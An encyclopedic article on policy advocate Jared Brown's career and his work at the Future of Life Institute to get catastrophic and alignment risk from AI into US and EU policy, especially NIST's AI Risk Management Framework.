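# Jared Brown's work on US policy for AI and catastrophic risk

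## Jared Brown's career and the institutions he worked in

Jared Brown is a public policy specialist who moved from disaster planning in the US government to advocacy on artificial intelligence (AI). He worked at the Department of Transportation and then at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), where he advised Congress on emergency management. In 2019 he joined two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), to present their concerns to lawmakers and federal officials. He became FLI's Director of U.S. and International Policy and held that post while the government was drafting its first general guidance on the risks of AI.

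Global catastrophic risk, the subject that connects the two halves of Brown's career, is the risk of an event that would kill or badly harm people worldwide, such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear war. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in twenty would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity could recover from it.

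AI is relevant to this field mainly because of the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The worry is that such a system might be both very capable and badly aligned, meaning that it fails to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Brown shared this worry, at least according to Lucas Perry, who hosted the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *On the Long Term Importance of Current AI Policy*. Perry introduced his two guests, Brown and another man, as concerned with the long-term and existential risks of AGI.

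### From disaster policy to advocacy

Brown earned a degree in psychology at the University of California, San Diego, and a master's in public policy at Georgetown University, where he specialized in humanitarian crises. The Natural Hazards Center, a disaster research center at the University of Colorado, described his early career in a 2012 profile, *Jared Brown*. Before joining the Congressional Research Service (CRS), he was a policy analyst in the Office of the Secretary at the Department of Transportation, where he worked on national security and emergency management. The department coordinates federal help with transport after disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes.

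By 2012 Brown was an analyst in emergency management and homeland security policy at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which is part of the Library of Congress and works only for Congress. Members and committees of either party can ask CRS how an existing law works or what a draft bill would change, and it keeps these exchanges confidential. It also writes general reports, which Congress has required it to publish since 2018. Its analysts can lay out options and their likely effects, but they do not recommend one. Brown's subjects included national preparedness and the government's emergency powers.

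This confidentiality limits what anyone can now say about his influence in those years, because outsiders can read the reports but cannot trace how a private briefing affected a bill.

Brown moved into advocacy in early 2019. In *GCRI Welcomes Special Advisor Jared Brown*, Seth Baum, GCRI's executive director, announced that Brown had recently left CRS and would be both Special Advisor for Government Affairs at GCRI and Senior Advisor for Government Affairs at FLI. Baum wanted help with outreach to the US government and valued Brown's "very practical knowledge" of how it works. Although employers tend to be generous when they welcome new colleagues, the 2012 profile supports this praise because it shows that Brown had spent years at CRS by the time he left.

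Baum also welcomed Brown in a March newsletter. The year must have been 2019, because GCRI's archive lists that newsletter before a July issue and a notice of a risk analysts' meeting in 2019, and the longer announcement refers readers to GCRI's summary of its accomplishments and plans for 2018–2019.

GCRI, one of his two new employers, is a nonpartisan think tank that Baum and the risk analyst Tony Barrett founded in 2011, after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis. It studies events that could seriously damage or destroy civilization, and tries to turn scholarship on them into advice that governments and companies can use. FLI, the other, was founded in 2014 and has a more public and political role. It campaigns for policies and gives grants. In 2015 it brought AI researchers together at a conference in Puerto Rico, one of the first large meetings on the safety of advanced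 AI. Two members of its European staff, Brakel and Uuk, described it in January 2022 as an independent nonprofit working to reduce "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies".

Moving into advocacy changed Brown's role as well as his subject. At CRS, members of Congress chose the questions, and he could not tell them what to do. As an advocate, he could pick the issue, recommend an answer and keep pressing for it. The move also had a disadvantage, because a congressional aide can take a CRS memo as neutral but has good reason to ask what FLI wants before relying on an FLI memo.

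Brown kept the GCRI post for at least a year. GCRI still described him as its special advisor in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, when it publicized his essay on the government's failure to prepare for catastrophes. His role at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) grew, and by January 2022 he was Director of U.S. and International Policy. An FLI newsletter from the first half of that year lists him as "U.S. Policy Director", which looks like a shortened form of the same title.

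*Jared Brown*, an undated profile from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists two further positions he held. CNAS is a Washington think tank on defense and foreign policy, and Brown was a member of its Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security. There he took part in discussions with people whose main interest was defense. Membership alone does not show that he wrote any of the task force's recommendations or agreed with all of them.

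His other position was President of the Action Fund on Emerging Technology and Risk. CNAS says his purpose both there and at FLI was to improve technology policy, particularly on AI, by reducing the risks that the technology poses to society. American advocacy groups often set up an "action fund" beside a charity because tax law limits how much a charity can lobby, while a social welfare organization can lobby much more freely. The Action Fund's name suggests this kind of arrangement, but this is a guess because CNAS does not give the fund's legal form.

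The CNAS profile is written in the present tense, but at least its account of Brown's job at FLI is out of date. By November 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *Landon Klein* listed Klein as Director of U.S. Policy. The institute's *Our people*, as it stood in July 2026, lists Michael Kleinman as Head of U.S. Policy and does not include Brown. Brown therefore handed over the US work between early 2022 and November 2024. He had left the staff by July 2026, and very probably well before.

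Brown reportedly moved next to Global Shield, an advocacy organization that works on all global catastrophic risks. The job would suit his background, but documentary support for the move is missing. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, Inc. (formerly known as Global Shield)*, a summary of federal disclosures, lists four lobbyists, not including Brown. Founders Pledge, one of Global Shield's funders, describes its launch in *Reducing global risks* but does not mention him. He could still have worked there, since a lobbying registration covers only the people who lobby under it and funders seldom list a grantee's staff. Global Shield's achievements should not be attributed to Brown without firmer evidence that he worked there.

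### How an outside group can affect federal policy

FLI and GCRI have no legal authority, so they can only try to persuade people who do. How much they achieve depends heavily on the kind of document that results. These documents are usually divided into hard law (binding statutes and regulations) and soft law (principles, standards and guidance that nobody is forced to follow).

A statute is the most powerful of these documents and the hardest to get. Both chambers of Congress must pass the same text, and the president must then sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. An advocate can offer wording to a member's staff, look for cosponsors, or suggest a witness for a hearing. Most free-standing bills die in committee, so it often makes more sense to get a paragraph into a large bill that Congress is almost certain to pass.

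A statute binds only those it addresses. A law could forbid companies to release untested models, or it could just require an agency to study model testing, which would leave the companies free to carry on as before. Both count as hard law, so "Congress passed an AI provision" can describe very different degrees of success.

Congress funds programs through a separate process that confuses many newcomers. It normally passes an authorization act, which creates a program and may set a figure for what it should cost, and then an appropriations act, which provides the money and is supposed to pass every year. A group can win authorization for a program but fail to win appropriations, leaving the program with little or nothing to spend. Agencies may spend only the money Congress has provided, and only for purposes it has allowed. Appropriations put no duty on AI developers, but they can pay for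 research and government expertise. Advocates have to defend that funding again the next year.

FLI put a good deal of effort into this route. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists eight bills that the institute's hired lobbyists worked on. Five are spending bills: the consolidated appropriations act for 2021, and four bills to fund commerce, justice and science programs in the fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Those four are relevant to AI safety because the programs they fund include the National Science Foundation, a major funder of academic computer science.

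The remaining three concern industrial and research policy. One of them is listed as the Supreme Court Security Funding Act of 2022. Congress replaced the text of that bill, and it became the CHIPS and Science Act, a very large package of support for semiconductor manufacturing and scientific research.

The three lobbyists had experience in Congress that suited them to the work. According to ProPublica, Tony Samp had been a senior policy advisor to Senator Martin Heinrich, a founder of the Senate's AI caucus, and Liz Albertine had been chief of staff to Representative Rosa DeLauro, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee in 2021 and 2022. The third, Nathaniel Bell, had also worked for a member of the House.

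Brown's name is not on that list, although he was pressing for more and better federal research funding for AI safety, according to the 2022 newsletter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The two records are compatible because the list covers only one engagement with outside lobbyists, and federal law does not count everyone who talks to officials as a lobbyist. A person who spends less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying does not have to register, and a written answer to an agency's public call for comments does not count as a lobbying contact. The disclosures are therefore poor evidence of what Brown did, though they are good evidence of where FLI spent money.

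Agencies can also make policy by issuing regulations where a statute gives them the power, and these bind private companies much as a statute does. An agency must normally publish a proposed regulation, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. If it ignores a serious objection, a court can strike the regulation down. A well-argued comment therefore has some legal force, even when it comes from a small organization.

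The agency that matters most for Brown's AI work, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mostly issues guidance, which is weaker than law. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce. It develops measurement methods and technical standards, and does not regulate the AI industry. Congress required it by law to write what became the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance on managing AI risk that NIST first issued in January 2023.

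Before drafting a document like this, an agency often publishes a request for information (RFI), a public call for comments that anyone can answer. FLI responded to one, with Brown as its contact. Unlike with a regulation, the agency has no general duty to reply to each point. Commenting is still attractive to an organization without many allies in Congress, because it takes little besides staff time and the officials who read the comments also write the text. It also leaves a dated public record, so readers can later compare FLI's request with the final wording. A match suggests that FLI had influence but doesn't prove it, because several organizations may have asked for the same thing, and the drafters may already have had it in mind.

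Companies can ignore voluntary guidance, so it is reasonable to object to spending scarce effort on it. The main reply is that voluntary documents sometimes become binding. A government department can require its suppliers to meet a standard by writing it into contracts, and a legislature can refer to the standard in a statute. Drafters in a hurry also tend to borrow existing definitions. This is an example of path dependency, in which an early policy decision narrows later ones. The argument has force, but it depends on someone taking a later step that the advocate does not control. Until then, a sentence about catastrophic risk in the AI RMF does not bind any developer.

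Brown shared the Future of Life Institute's work on NIST with a colleague, Richard Mallah, its Director of AI Projects. The institute named Mallah as the panelist at a NIST workshop on the framework in the same 2022 newsletter that reported Brown's advocacy for research funding.

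## Making the case for early work on AI policy

Brown gave his fullest public argument for early work on AI policy in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode released on 18 February 2020. The other guest was Nicolas Moës, an economist who represented the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society in Brussels. They agreed about most things but supplied different parts of the case, with Brown speaking mainly from experience of Washington and Moës from experience of the EU.

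Perry, the host, asked why anyone who feared AGI should care about the AI policy of 2020, when governments were busy with issues like biased algorithms and self-driving cars. Brown began by recalling that the US government had paid very little attention to AI in 2016 and 2017. Since then, governments, companies and nonprofits had produced about 80 sets of AI principles, none of them binding. He thought the most important were those of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, because the United States and most of the EU had endorsed them.

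By early 2020 Brown saw governments starting to turn such principles into binding law. In the US, two White House offices had drafted principles for federal agencies to follow when regulating AI. In the EU, the European Commission was about to publish a White Paper setting out its options for legislation. He expected governments to settle on a general approach first and then write rules to fit it for particular fields, such as cars or medical devices. Whoever influenced the general approach would therefore influence many of the later rules.

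Brown argued that the work was urgent because governments typically turn to an issue no more than once every five or ten years. Someone who arrived in three years with a brilliant idea, he said, would probably find that the formative AI law had already passed. He offered no data for this interval, which fits large statutes fairly well but not spending bills or the annual defense act.

Brown also argued that early AI laws set a precedent. Legislators dislike fundamentally reforming existing laws, so if the first AI laws dealt properly with safety, later legislators would probably leave those parts alone. This path dependency helps advocates only if the early text still makes sense after the technology changes. He therefore wanted "evergreen" policy, written to adapt to more powerful AI, and he wanted people worried about AGI to join short-term policymaking to secure it.

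Moës added that officials trust advisers who have worked with them for years, so people who waited until AGI was close would have to compete with many advisers who already had 10 or 20 years' experience. If they came early but talked only about AGI, officials might dismiss them as irrelevant. He also thought that legislators copy existing text, so a passage on robustness or value alignment might reappear almost word for word in a new law a decade later, even if the people who had asked for it no longer had any influence.

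Moës and Brown differed slightly on how late it already was. Moës felt that everybody in Brussels already knew each other and that a newcomer could hardly affect the bargaining. Brown did not go that far. He compared industry to the queen on a chessboard that was still filling up, and he wanted nonprofits to offer advice so that it would not come only from companies.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

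Brown cited the first use of nuclear weapons as an example of how one decision can shape all later ones. By dropping two atomic bombs on Japan, the United States showed the world the power of the weapon and its own willingness to use it, and nobody can know how nuclear policy would have developed otherwise. He expected AI policy to have turning points that might be as fundamental, and he warned that people not involved in the decisions might not notice them. The example shows that such decisions exist, but it gives little help with recognizing one in advance, and few clauses in a regulation are as obviously important as the bombing of Hiroshima.

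Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, were a closer comparison. Brown described two worlds 30 years in the future, one where countries had never agreed on any limits and armies used the weapons indiscriminately, and one where countries had banned them completely. He thought governments in the second world would be better prepared to manage unaligned AGI because they would already have worked together to control a dangerous form of AI.

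Brown also gave the example of yearly research budgets, which divide money between making AI safer and making it more capable. He urged listeners who wanted more safety research to press for it. This is good advice, but budgets are a poor example of a closing window because an advocate who loses one year can try again the next. They create path dependency only through what the money pays for, such as trained researchers, who take years to replace.

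Moës opened the discussion of influence across borders with the "Brussels effect". A company that sells worldwide often finds it cheapest to apply the rules of the strictest large market everywhere, and foreign legislators may also copy those rules. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, had spread in both ways. Brown suggested calling it the "Brussels and the Sacramento effect", because California had adopted a privacy law that borrowed heavily from the European one and would rank as the world's sixth or seventh largest economy. He was unsure how long the effect would last, since critics of these laws might push other governments to regulate first.

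### Racing and unofficial diplomacy

Competition between countries was the hardest case for this optimism. Brown accepted the basic worry that two countries or companies racing to be first will cut corners on safety. When Perry suggested that racing for raw capability looked rational, Brown replied that this depends on how much risk each side sees in unaligned AI, and that the calculation would change if both came to see it as a shared loss.

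An invented numerical example makes his point easier to check. Two countries each choose between racing and developing AI carefully, and higher numbers are better. In the second row, both countries lose two points whenever at least one races, because racing makes a disaster more likely.

| | Both careful | One races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared loss | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 each |
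| Shared loss of 2 | 3 each | 2 for the racer, −1 for the other | 0 each |

Without the shared loss, each country does better by racing, no matter what the other does. With it, each does better by matching what it expects the other to do. If the other is careful, being careful yields 3 rather than 2, and if the other races, racing yields 0 rather than −1. The danger therefore ends the race only if both countries believe in it and each trusts that the other does.

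Brown's case for diplomacy therefore matters to his argument about racing. He supported Track 2 talks, which are between private experts, and Track 1.5 talks, which mix experts with officials. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, had recommended such talks with China and Russia on AI safety. Brown's main precedent was the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met throughout the Cold War. He also cited a recent US defense act that encouraged military-to-military contact, potentially even with North Korea and Iran, to prevent miscalculation.

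Moës put more weight on institutions. He granted that countries would race on capabilities, but thought it possible to create a body that both sides accepted as legitimate and that would enforce their promises. His addition matters because talks alone cannot stop a country from cheating. Brown had praised the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of rivals reaching a common understanding, yet the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program. Recent diplomacy has been discouraging too. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of AI regulation by the Washington think tank CSIS, international meetings on AI have moved from safety and governance toward sovereignty, investment and adoption.

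### The warning about liability

When asked which decisions governments faced soonest, Brown put liability first. Someone has to pay when an autonomous vehicle hits a school bus or an algorithm violates people's civil rights, and the choice of who pays affects how careful everyone is. In the transcript, he advises governments "to not provide blanket liability to AI" just to encourage its adoption. He went on to say that the policy would lead people to use AI unquestioningly and surrender their decisions to it. Making people liable for everything would have the opposite effect, so he almost certainly meant blanket protection from liability.

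He had used the full phrase two months before in *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (2019), an episode in which the Future of Life Institute's staff discussed their year. He was describing the institute's comments on a Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposal to give landlords and lenders "blanket liability protection" for decisions they made with algorithms that met certain technical standards. Brown imagined a bank officer who thinks an applicant deserves a loan that the algorithm has rejected. Few officers would overrule the algorithm, because the bank could then be sued, whereas the law would protect it if they followed the algorithm.

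This reasoning depends on the rule treating the two cases differently. A rule that left the bank responsible in both would give the officer no reason to prefer either one. HUD's proposal did treat them very differently. Axios' *A proposed HUD rule on AI could allow for housing discrimination* (2019) reported that the proposal would shield institutions using other companies' AI tools whether or not they knew of a problem.

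HUD issued its final rule in September 2020 despite critics' objections. According to New America's *HUD’s New Rule Paves the Way for Rampant Algorithmic Discrimination* (2020), the rule removed the "disparate impact" test from most housing cases involving algorithms. That test covers policies that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. A federal court blocked the rule within weeks, and HUD restored its older standard in 2023. The warning about incentives still stands, but the case gives little support to the idea that early AI rules last.

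### Small wins and the EU's White Paper

Brown's daily work was more modest than the podcast argument might suggest. In the December 2019 episode, he said he looked for small policy changes whose benefits would add up over time. His larger aim was to destigmatize discussion of global catastrophic risk, so that he could tell a security official what he worked on without seeming odd. He did much of this in unrecorded private conversations.

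Brown claimed one early success. The institute had commented on NIST's 2019 plan for federal work on AI standards, and he said he knew "for a fact" that the comments had improved it, because he had talked to the lead authors. The claim rests only on his word, but he also admitted that advocates rarely learn why officials changed a text, which makes it more credible.

In the Future of Life Institute's episode *Max Tegmark and the FLI Team on 2020 and Existential Risk Reduction* (2021), Brown chose the responses to the EU's White Paper as his favorite project of 2020. The institute had worked on them with several like-minded groups, including Moës's. He called the EU's plans "bedrock policymaking for many, many years to come". He also drew lessons from COVID-19 about preparing for disasters and asked colleagues to help NIST with what became the AI RMF.

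The groups coordinated their responses to the EU but submitted them separately. Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues at Cambridge sent *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (2020), and the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford sent *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

The Future of Life Institute's *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”* (2020) does not name Brown, so it is evidence of the institute's position and only indirectly of his. It does match his later summary, and it is the best available example of what evergreen policy might contain. It focuses on AI that keeps learning after it is sold. Such products were still uncommon in 2020, but they expose a weakness in ordinary safety law, under which a product is tested before sale and assumed to stay the same.

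The institute distinguished two kinds of products that keep learning in use. A voice assistant may learn from all its users through one central model, which the maker can monitor and retest. Office cleaning robots may instead learn separately in each building and gradually become different systems, many of which the maker cannot monitor. The institute wanted makers to submit such products for repeated safety assessments, at intervals that officials would set for each one. For the robots, it suggested auditing a random sample.

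The institute also wanted to restrict two legal defenses. One lets a producer escape liability if science could not have revealed the defect when the product went on sale, and the other applies if the defect arose only after sale. The institute argued that neither should normally protect the maker of a learning system, because such systems are known to develop in unforeseen ways and customers buy them for their ability to change. It allowed exceptions, such as when a customer had disconnected the product from safety updates.

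Finally, the White Paper divided AI into high-risk uses and everything else. The institute feared that companies would work hard to stay out of the high-risk group to avoid nearly all the new duties. It preferred several levels of risk and cited a German commission's proposal for five, with a ban at the highest level.

Some of what the institute recommended is now EU law. The AI Act has more than two levels of risk, including a short list of banned practices, and it requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. A 2024 directive on product liability treats software as a product and narrows the defense for later defects. The institute got less than it wanted on repeated assessments, because a provider can avoid a new assessment for changes that it planned and documented at the start. It is impossible to say how much of the rest came from the institute's comments, because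 the German commission had already proposed risk levels and the EU's own liability experts had criticized one of the two defenses.

### Objections to acting early

If early rules are hard to change, early work on AI policy is dangerous as well as valuable, because mistakes in those rules will also be hard to fix. This is especially true when nobody yet knows what the technology will do. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that favors independent verification of AI, expressed a version of this worry in 2026. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced, he said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

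Brown's answer is evergreen drafting, which only partly solves the problem. A law can stay current if it gives officials room to adjust, as the proposal for flexible reassessments would have done. But this flexibility also means that advocates give up some control over how the law adapts, and a less interested government can do very little.

The sharpest criticism of the argument came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, in response to the Future of Life Institute's *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020). The letter's signatories told the European Commission that laws can "set powerful precedents" and outlast their intended lifespan. Moës signed it. Brown is not on the published list of signatories, but the letter's reasoning was close to his. ITIF's *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls* (2020) rejected the theory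 that "if you don't regulate now, it's too late". ITIF argued that governments had left the internet largely alone for two decades and still had plenty of time to act, and that nobody in 1995 could have written sensible rules for social media.

ITIF also thought AI was extremely unlikely to come anywhere near intelligence in the foreseeable future, a judgment that has held up worse than its point about prediction. But the signatories had asked the Commission to allow for several possible forms of future AI, without claiming to know which it would take, and that requires much less foresight.

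Moës raised a more practical difficulty in the podcast. He said that it was "still too early" to discuss AGI with policymakers in Brussels, apart from a couple who were interested. Many officials saw AI as an opportunity and would not welcome a pessimistic story about it. His solution was to work on present-day safety and fairness to prepare for later discussion of AGI. This is compatible with Brown's closing remark that it is "never too early" to engage, but advocates who do not mention the systems they fear may end up with a law that does not cover those systems.

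### The forecast compared with later law

That is roughly what happened in the EU at first. The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, fourteen months after the podcast. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, which suits a medical device but not a model that can both write code and give legal advice. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the EU "scrambled to modify" the Act to deal with generative models, according to CSIS.

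The Act came into force in August 2024. It is binding and covers many sectors, so Brown was right about where EU regulation was heading, but he was wrong about the timing. Someone who arrived in 2023, three years after the podcast, would have come at one of the best times to influence the law. The final text puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, and its preamble even mentions problems of control and of alignment with human intent.

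The EU has also reopened the Act much sooner than Brown's five to ten years. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the duties on high-risk systems, and an amendment followed. But legislators kept the Act's basic structure, which fits his claim that they avoid fundamental reform.

The United States has not passed a general, binding law on AI. President Biden issued a broad executive order in October 2023 that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The revocation shows how quickly early policy can disappear, but it does not refute a claim about statutes, which a president cannot cancel alone. The government's AI testing institute, founded under Biden, has lasted longer. The Trump administration kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and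 Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) discussed a plan that would rely on CAISI's staff and tools to check new models.

Brown's decision to include Sacramento alongside Brussels looks better than most of his forecast. In September 2025 California passed a law that makes large developers of the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York soon adopted a similar law, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus around such frameworks. Legislators are copying one another much as Moës predicted, although the law they are copying dates from 2025 rather than from the period when he and Brown were urging people to hurry.

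Before the spring of 2026, the White House dealt with AI risk mainly by trying to override state safety laws, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). In June, two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft federal framework that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock thought it was the best framework yet proposed, but judged that the override made it harmful on balance.

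Congress then sped up. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of their draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, seven weeks after publishing it, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

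By December there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions of their models that harm others, the opposite of the liability protection Brown feared. None is law, so it is still possible to influence the formative American statute, which Brown thought almost seven years ago might pass within a few years.

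Bullock dates the change of mood in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. In both Washington and Brussels, then, politicians returned to the subject more because of a new model than because of any regular cycle. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, had given a reason for early work that fits this pattern better than Brown's. In the December 2019 episode, he told people in AI policy not to despair if leaders ignored them. He said they should work out detailed proposals and build agreement among experts, because something bad would eventually happen and leaders would then need a plan.

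## Getting catastrophic risk into federal AI guidance and law

Congress ordered the AI RMF in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which gave NIST two years to write it. The act was part of the annual defense authorization bill, which President Trump vetoed in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

In a 2021 newsletter, the Future of Life Institute mentioned its work in support of the act. Brown was its senior adviser for government affairs, so he very likely took part, but no good evidence links him to a particular provision. Tony Samp, one of FLI's outside lobbyists, has a much stronger claim to have shaped the act. According to DLA Piper, the law firm where he leads work on AI policy, Samp was the principal author of the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a $2.2 billion Senate bill whose core provisions became law in January 2021.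 But he wrote it as an aide to Senator Heinrich, so FLI cannot take credit for it.

FLI's work on other bills is also hard to assess, because ProPublica lists the bills the group's lobbyists worked on but not their positions, and the defense bill is not on the list. FLI was still involved in NIST's budget after Brown had handed over the US work. In May 2025 it signed Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025) with Anthropic, Carnegie Mellon University and 21 other organizations.

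Congress put catastrophic risk into law in 2022 with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, but the law is about government preparedness. Brown's part in federal AI policy is much easier to trace at NIST.

### What FLI asked for in 2021

NIST published its request for information in July 2021, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered with ten comments. Brown was the contact for FLI's *Response to the request for Information*, and FLI listed him as the responder in a second copy, *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). This ties him more closely to the text than anyone else, although organizations often list whoever will handle the agency's questions, and some of the comments were based on his colleagues' research.

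The first comment concerned effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". FLI wanted NIST to look at them in terms both of the alignment of increasingly powerful AI and of aggregate risk, meaning harm that is small or unlikely in each case but large when summed over many users or uses.

FLI illustrated aggregate risk with social media algorithms that recommend content. It wrote that most users may be unaffected, but that harm to even 0.1% of them could matter to society as a whole. On a platform with one billion users, 0.1% is one million people. A company could easily miss the problem in testing. If it studied 1,000 randomly chosen users, it would find one who was harmed on average, with a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of finding none.

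The 0.1% was hypothetical, and FLI did not estimate the true figure. The example also involves a large social harm well short of a global catastrophe. That probably made it easier for a standards agency to accept than FLI's other concern, that misaligned AI might endanger human life as a whole.

To support the point about alignment, FLI quoted a White House document in which the Office of Management and Budget warned federal agencies that an AI system's pursuit of its goals might diverge from what people originally intended. The document was the final version of the regulatory principles that Brown had discussed in draft on the 2020 podcast, so FLI was already using an early government text to influence a later one.

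### How NIST used the passage

NIST adopted much of this comment three months later. The table compares FLI's wording with that of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, published on 13 December 2021.

| FLI, September 2021 | NIST, December 2021 |
|---|---|
| "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" | the same |
| "catastrophic or even existential risks to society" | "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks to society" |
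| "aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects" | the same |
| "alignment of evermore powerful advanced or general AI systems" | "alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems" |

The FLI and NIST passages share two identical 20-word stretches. One includes the clumsy phrase "effects from AI systems that are characterized as being", which two writers are unlikely to have produced independently. NIST's few changes made the passage more cautious. It cut the words "existential" and "general", which removed the references to human extinction and to anything like AGI. It also presented these effects as one example of what makes AI risk unusual, while FLI had called them one of the greatest challenges.

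In a letter of 25 January 2022, the Future of Life Institute (2022) still thanked NIST for its "sensible inclusion" of these risks, without mentioning that FLI had supplied the words. Brown signed the letter with Anthony Aguirre, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Richard Mallah. FLI called the passage a step toward making such ideas mainstream, which had been one of Brown's aims since at least 2019.

NIST dropped the passage from the first full draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), published in March 2022. It still noted that some risks might be unlikely in the short term but have serious effects, and that an unacceptable risk raised the question of whether to build the system at all. In comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute asked for the "re-incorporation" of catastrophic risk in version 1.0. The comments carry only the institute's name, with Gutierrez as contact,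 so Brown's part in them is unknown.

The same comments broke aggregate risk into six types that testers should look for:

- Accumulated risk comes from small harms that add up over time.
- Accrued risk comes from events that are unlikely in any short period but likely over a long one. A disaster with a 1% chance each year, for instance, has about a 26% chance of happening within 30 years.
- Correlation risk arises when many copies of a system act alike, as when trading programs all sell at once.
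- Latent risk appears only after release, perhaps because people find new uses for the system or because a larger version has new abilities.
- Compounding risk needs a second problem to set it off.
- Adversarial risk comes from people searching for inputs that make the system fail.

This was more useful to a company than the original passage, because it told testers what to look for.

The second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, from August 2022, mentioned catastrophic risk again, though in a different place. NIST advised that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until developers had sufficiently mitigated the risks. The concept paper had described such risks without advising developers what to do about them.

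NIST kept little of the original passage. It paired each of the four adjectives with its opposite, so that a risk may be long-term or short-term, unlikely or likely, systemic or local, and severe or minor. The terms are in FLI's order, but a reader would no longer learn from them that unlikely disasters deserve special attention.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, released on 26 January 2023, kept both the scale and the advice to stop, but changed the advice slightly. It broadened the advice from "some cases" of the highest risk, as in the second draft, to cases of "unacceptable negative risk" in general. But developers may now resume once they have "managed" the risk, and NIST's concept paper had listed accepting a risk as one way to manage it. NIST also declined to set a level of acceptable risk for everyone. Where no law or industry rule sets one,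 each organization chooses its own, so a developer can largely decide for itself whether the advice applies.

### What happened to FLI's other requests

FLI had also wanted NIST to treat generality, the range of tasks a system can do, as a measurable trait that affects how far people should trust it. General systems need more testing because they can behave in ways that narrow ones cannot. For example, a system that reads X-rays, writes code and makes plans can fail in many more ways than one that only reads X-rays. Generality is not among the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in Version 1.0, which include safety, security and fairness. NIST does use the word "generalizability", but to mean that a system keeps working well when conditions change.

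This omission soon mattered, because ChatGPT had come out two months before version 1.0. NIST partly addressed the omission in July 2024 with a companion profile on generative AI, which covers risks such as AI helping people make chemical or biological weapons.

In a related request, FLI asked for a method of handling risk that did not depend on knowing a system's uses in advance. A company can estimate risk by listing a product's uses, multiplying the probability of harm in each by its severity, and adding up the results. But the total leaves out uses that nobody thought of, and the public will find many of these for a general system. FLI suggested designing systems to recognize when a task is beyond them and having testers deliberately look for unplanned uses.

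Version 1.0 of NIST's framework partly reflected this advice. It asked that systems minimize harm even in unexpected settings and acknowledged that developers often do not know how others will use their products, but it still told organizations to rank risks "within a given context of use". NIST needed little persuading to consider unanticipated outcomes and misuse, since its original request had already said the framework should do so.

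FLI's most frequent request was for loyal AI systems, by which it meant systems that serve their users' interests and openly disclose any conflict with the interests of the company that provides them. A bank's AI financial assistant would be disloyal if it steered customers toward the bank's own funds without telling them. FLI pointed out that human doctors and lawyers have legal duties to avoid such conflicts, and wanted similar expectations for AI that does their work. The idea came from a paper that Aguirre, FLI's vice president, wrote with three others.

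NIST did not add loyalty to its list. The closest item is transparency, which FLI had already called insufficient. A company can publish a lot about how its assistant works and still design it to exploit the people who use it.

FLI also asked NIST to consider a confidential database of AI incidents. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and other groups, already had a public one, but firms have little reason to report their own failures to it. Aviation has a confidential system, run by NASA, through which American pilots can report near misses. In version 1.0, NIST encouraged organizations to document risks using evidence from incidents, but it did not create a shared database, so companies can learn from their own failures without telling competitors about them.

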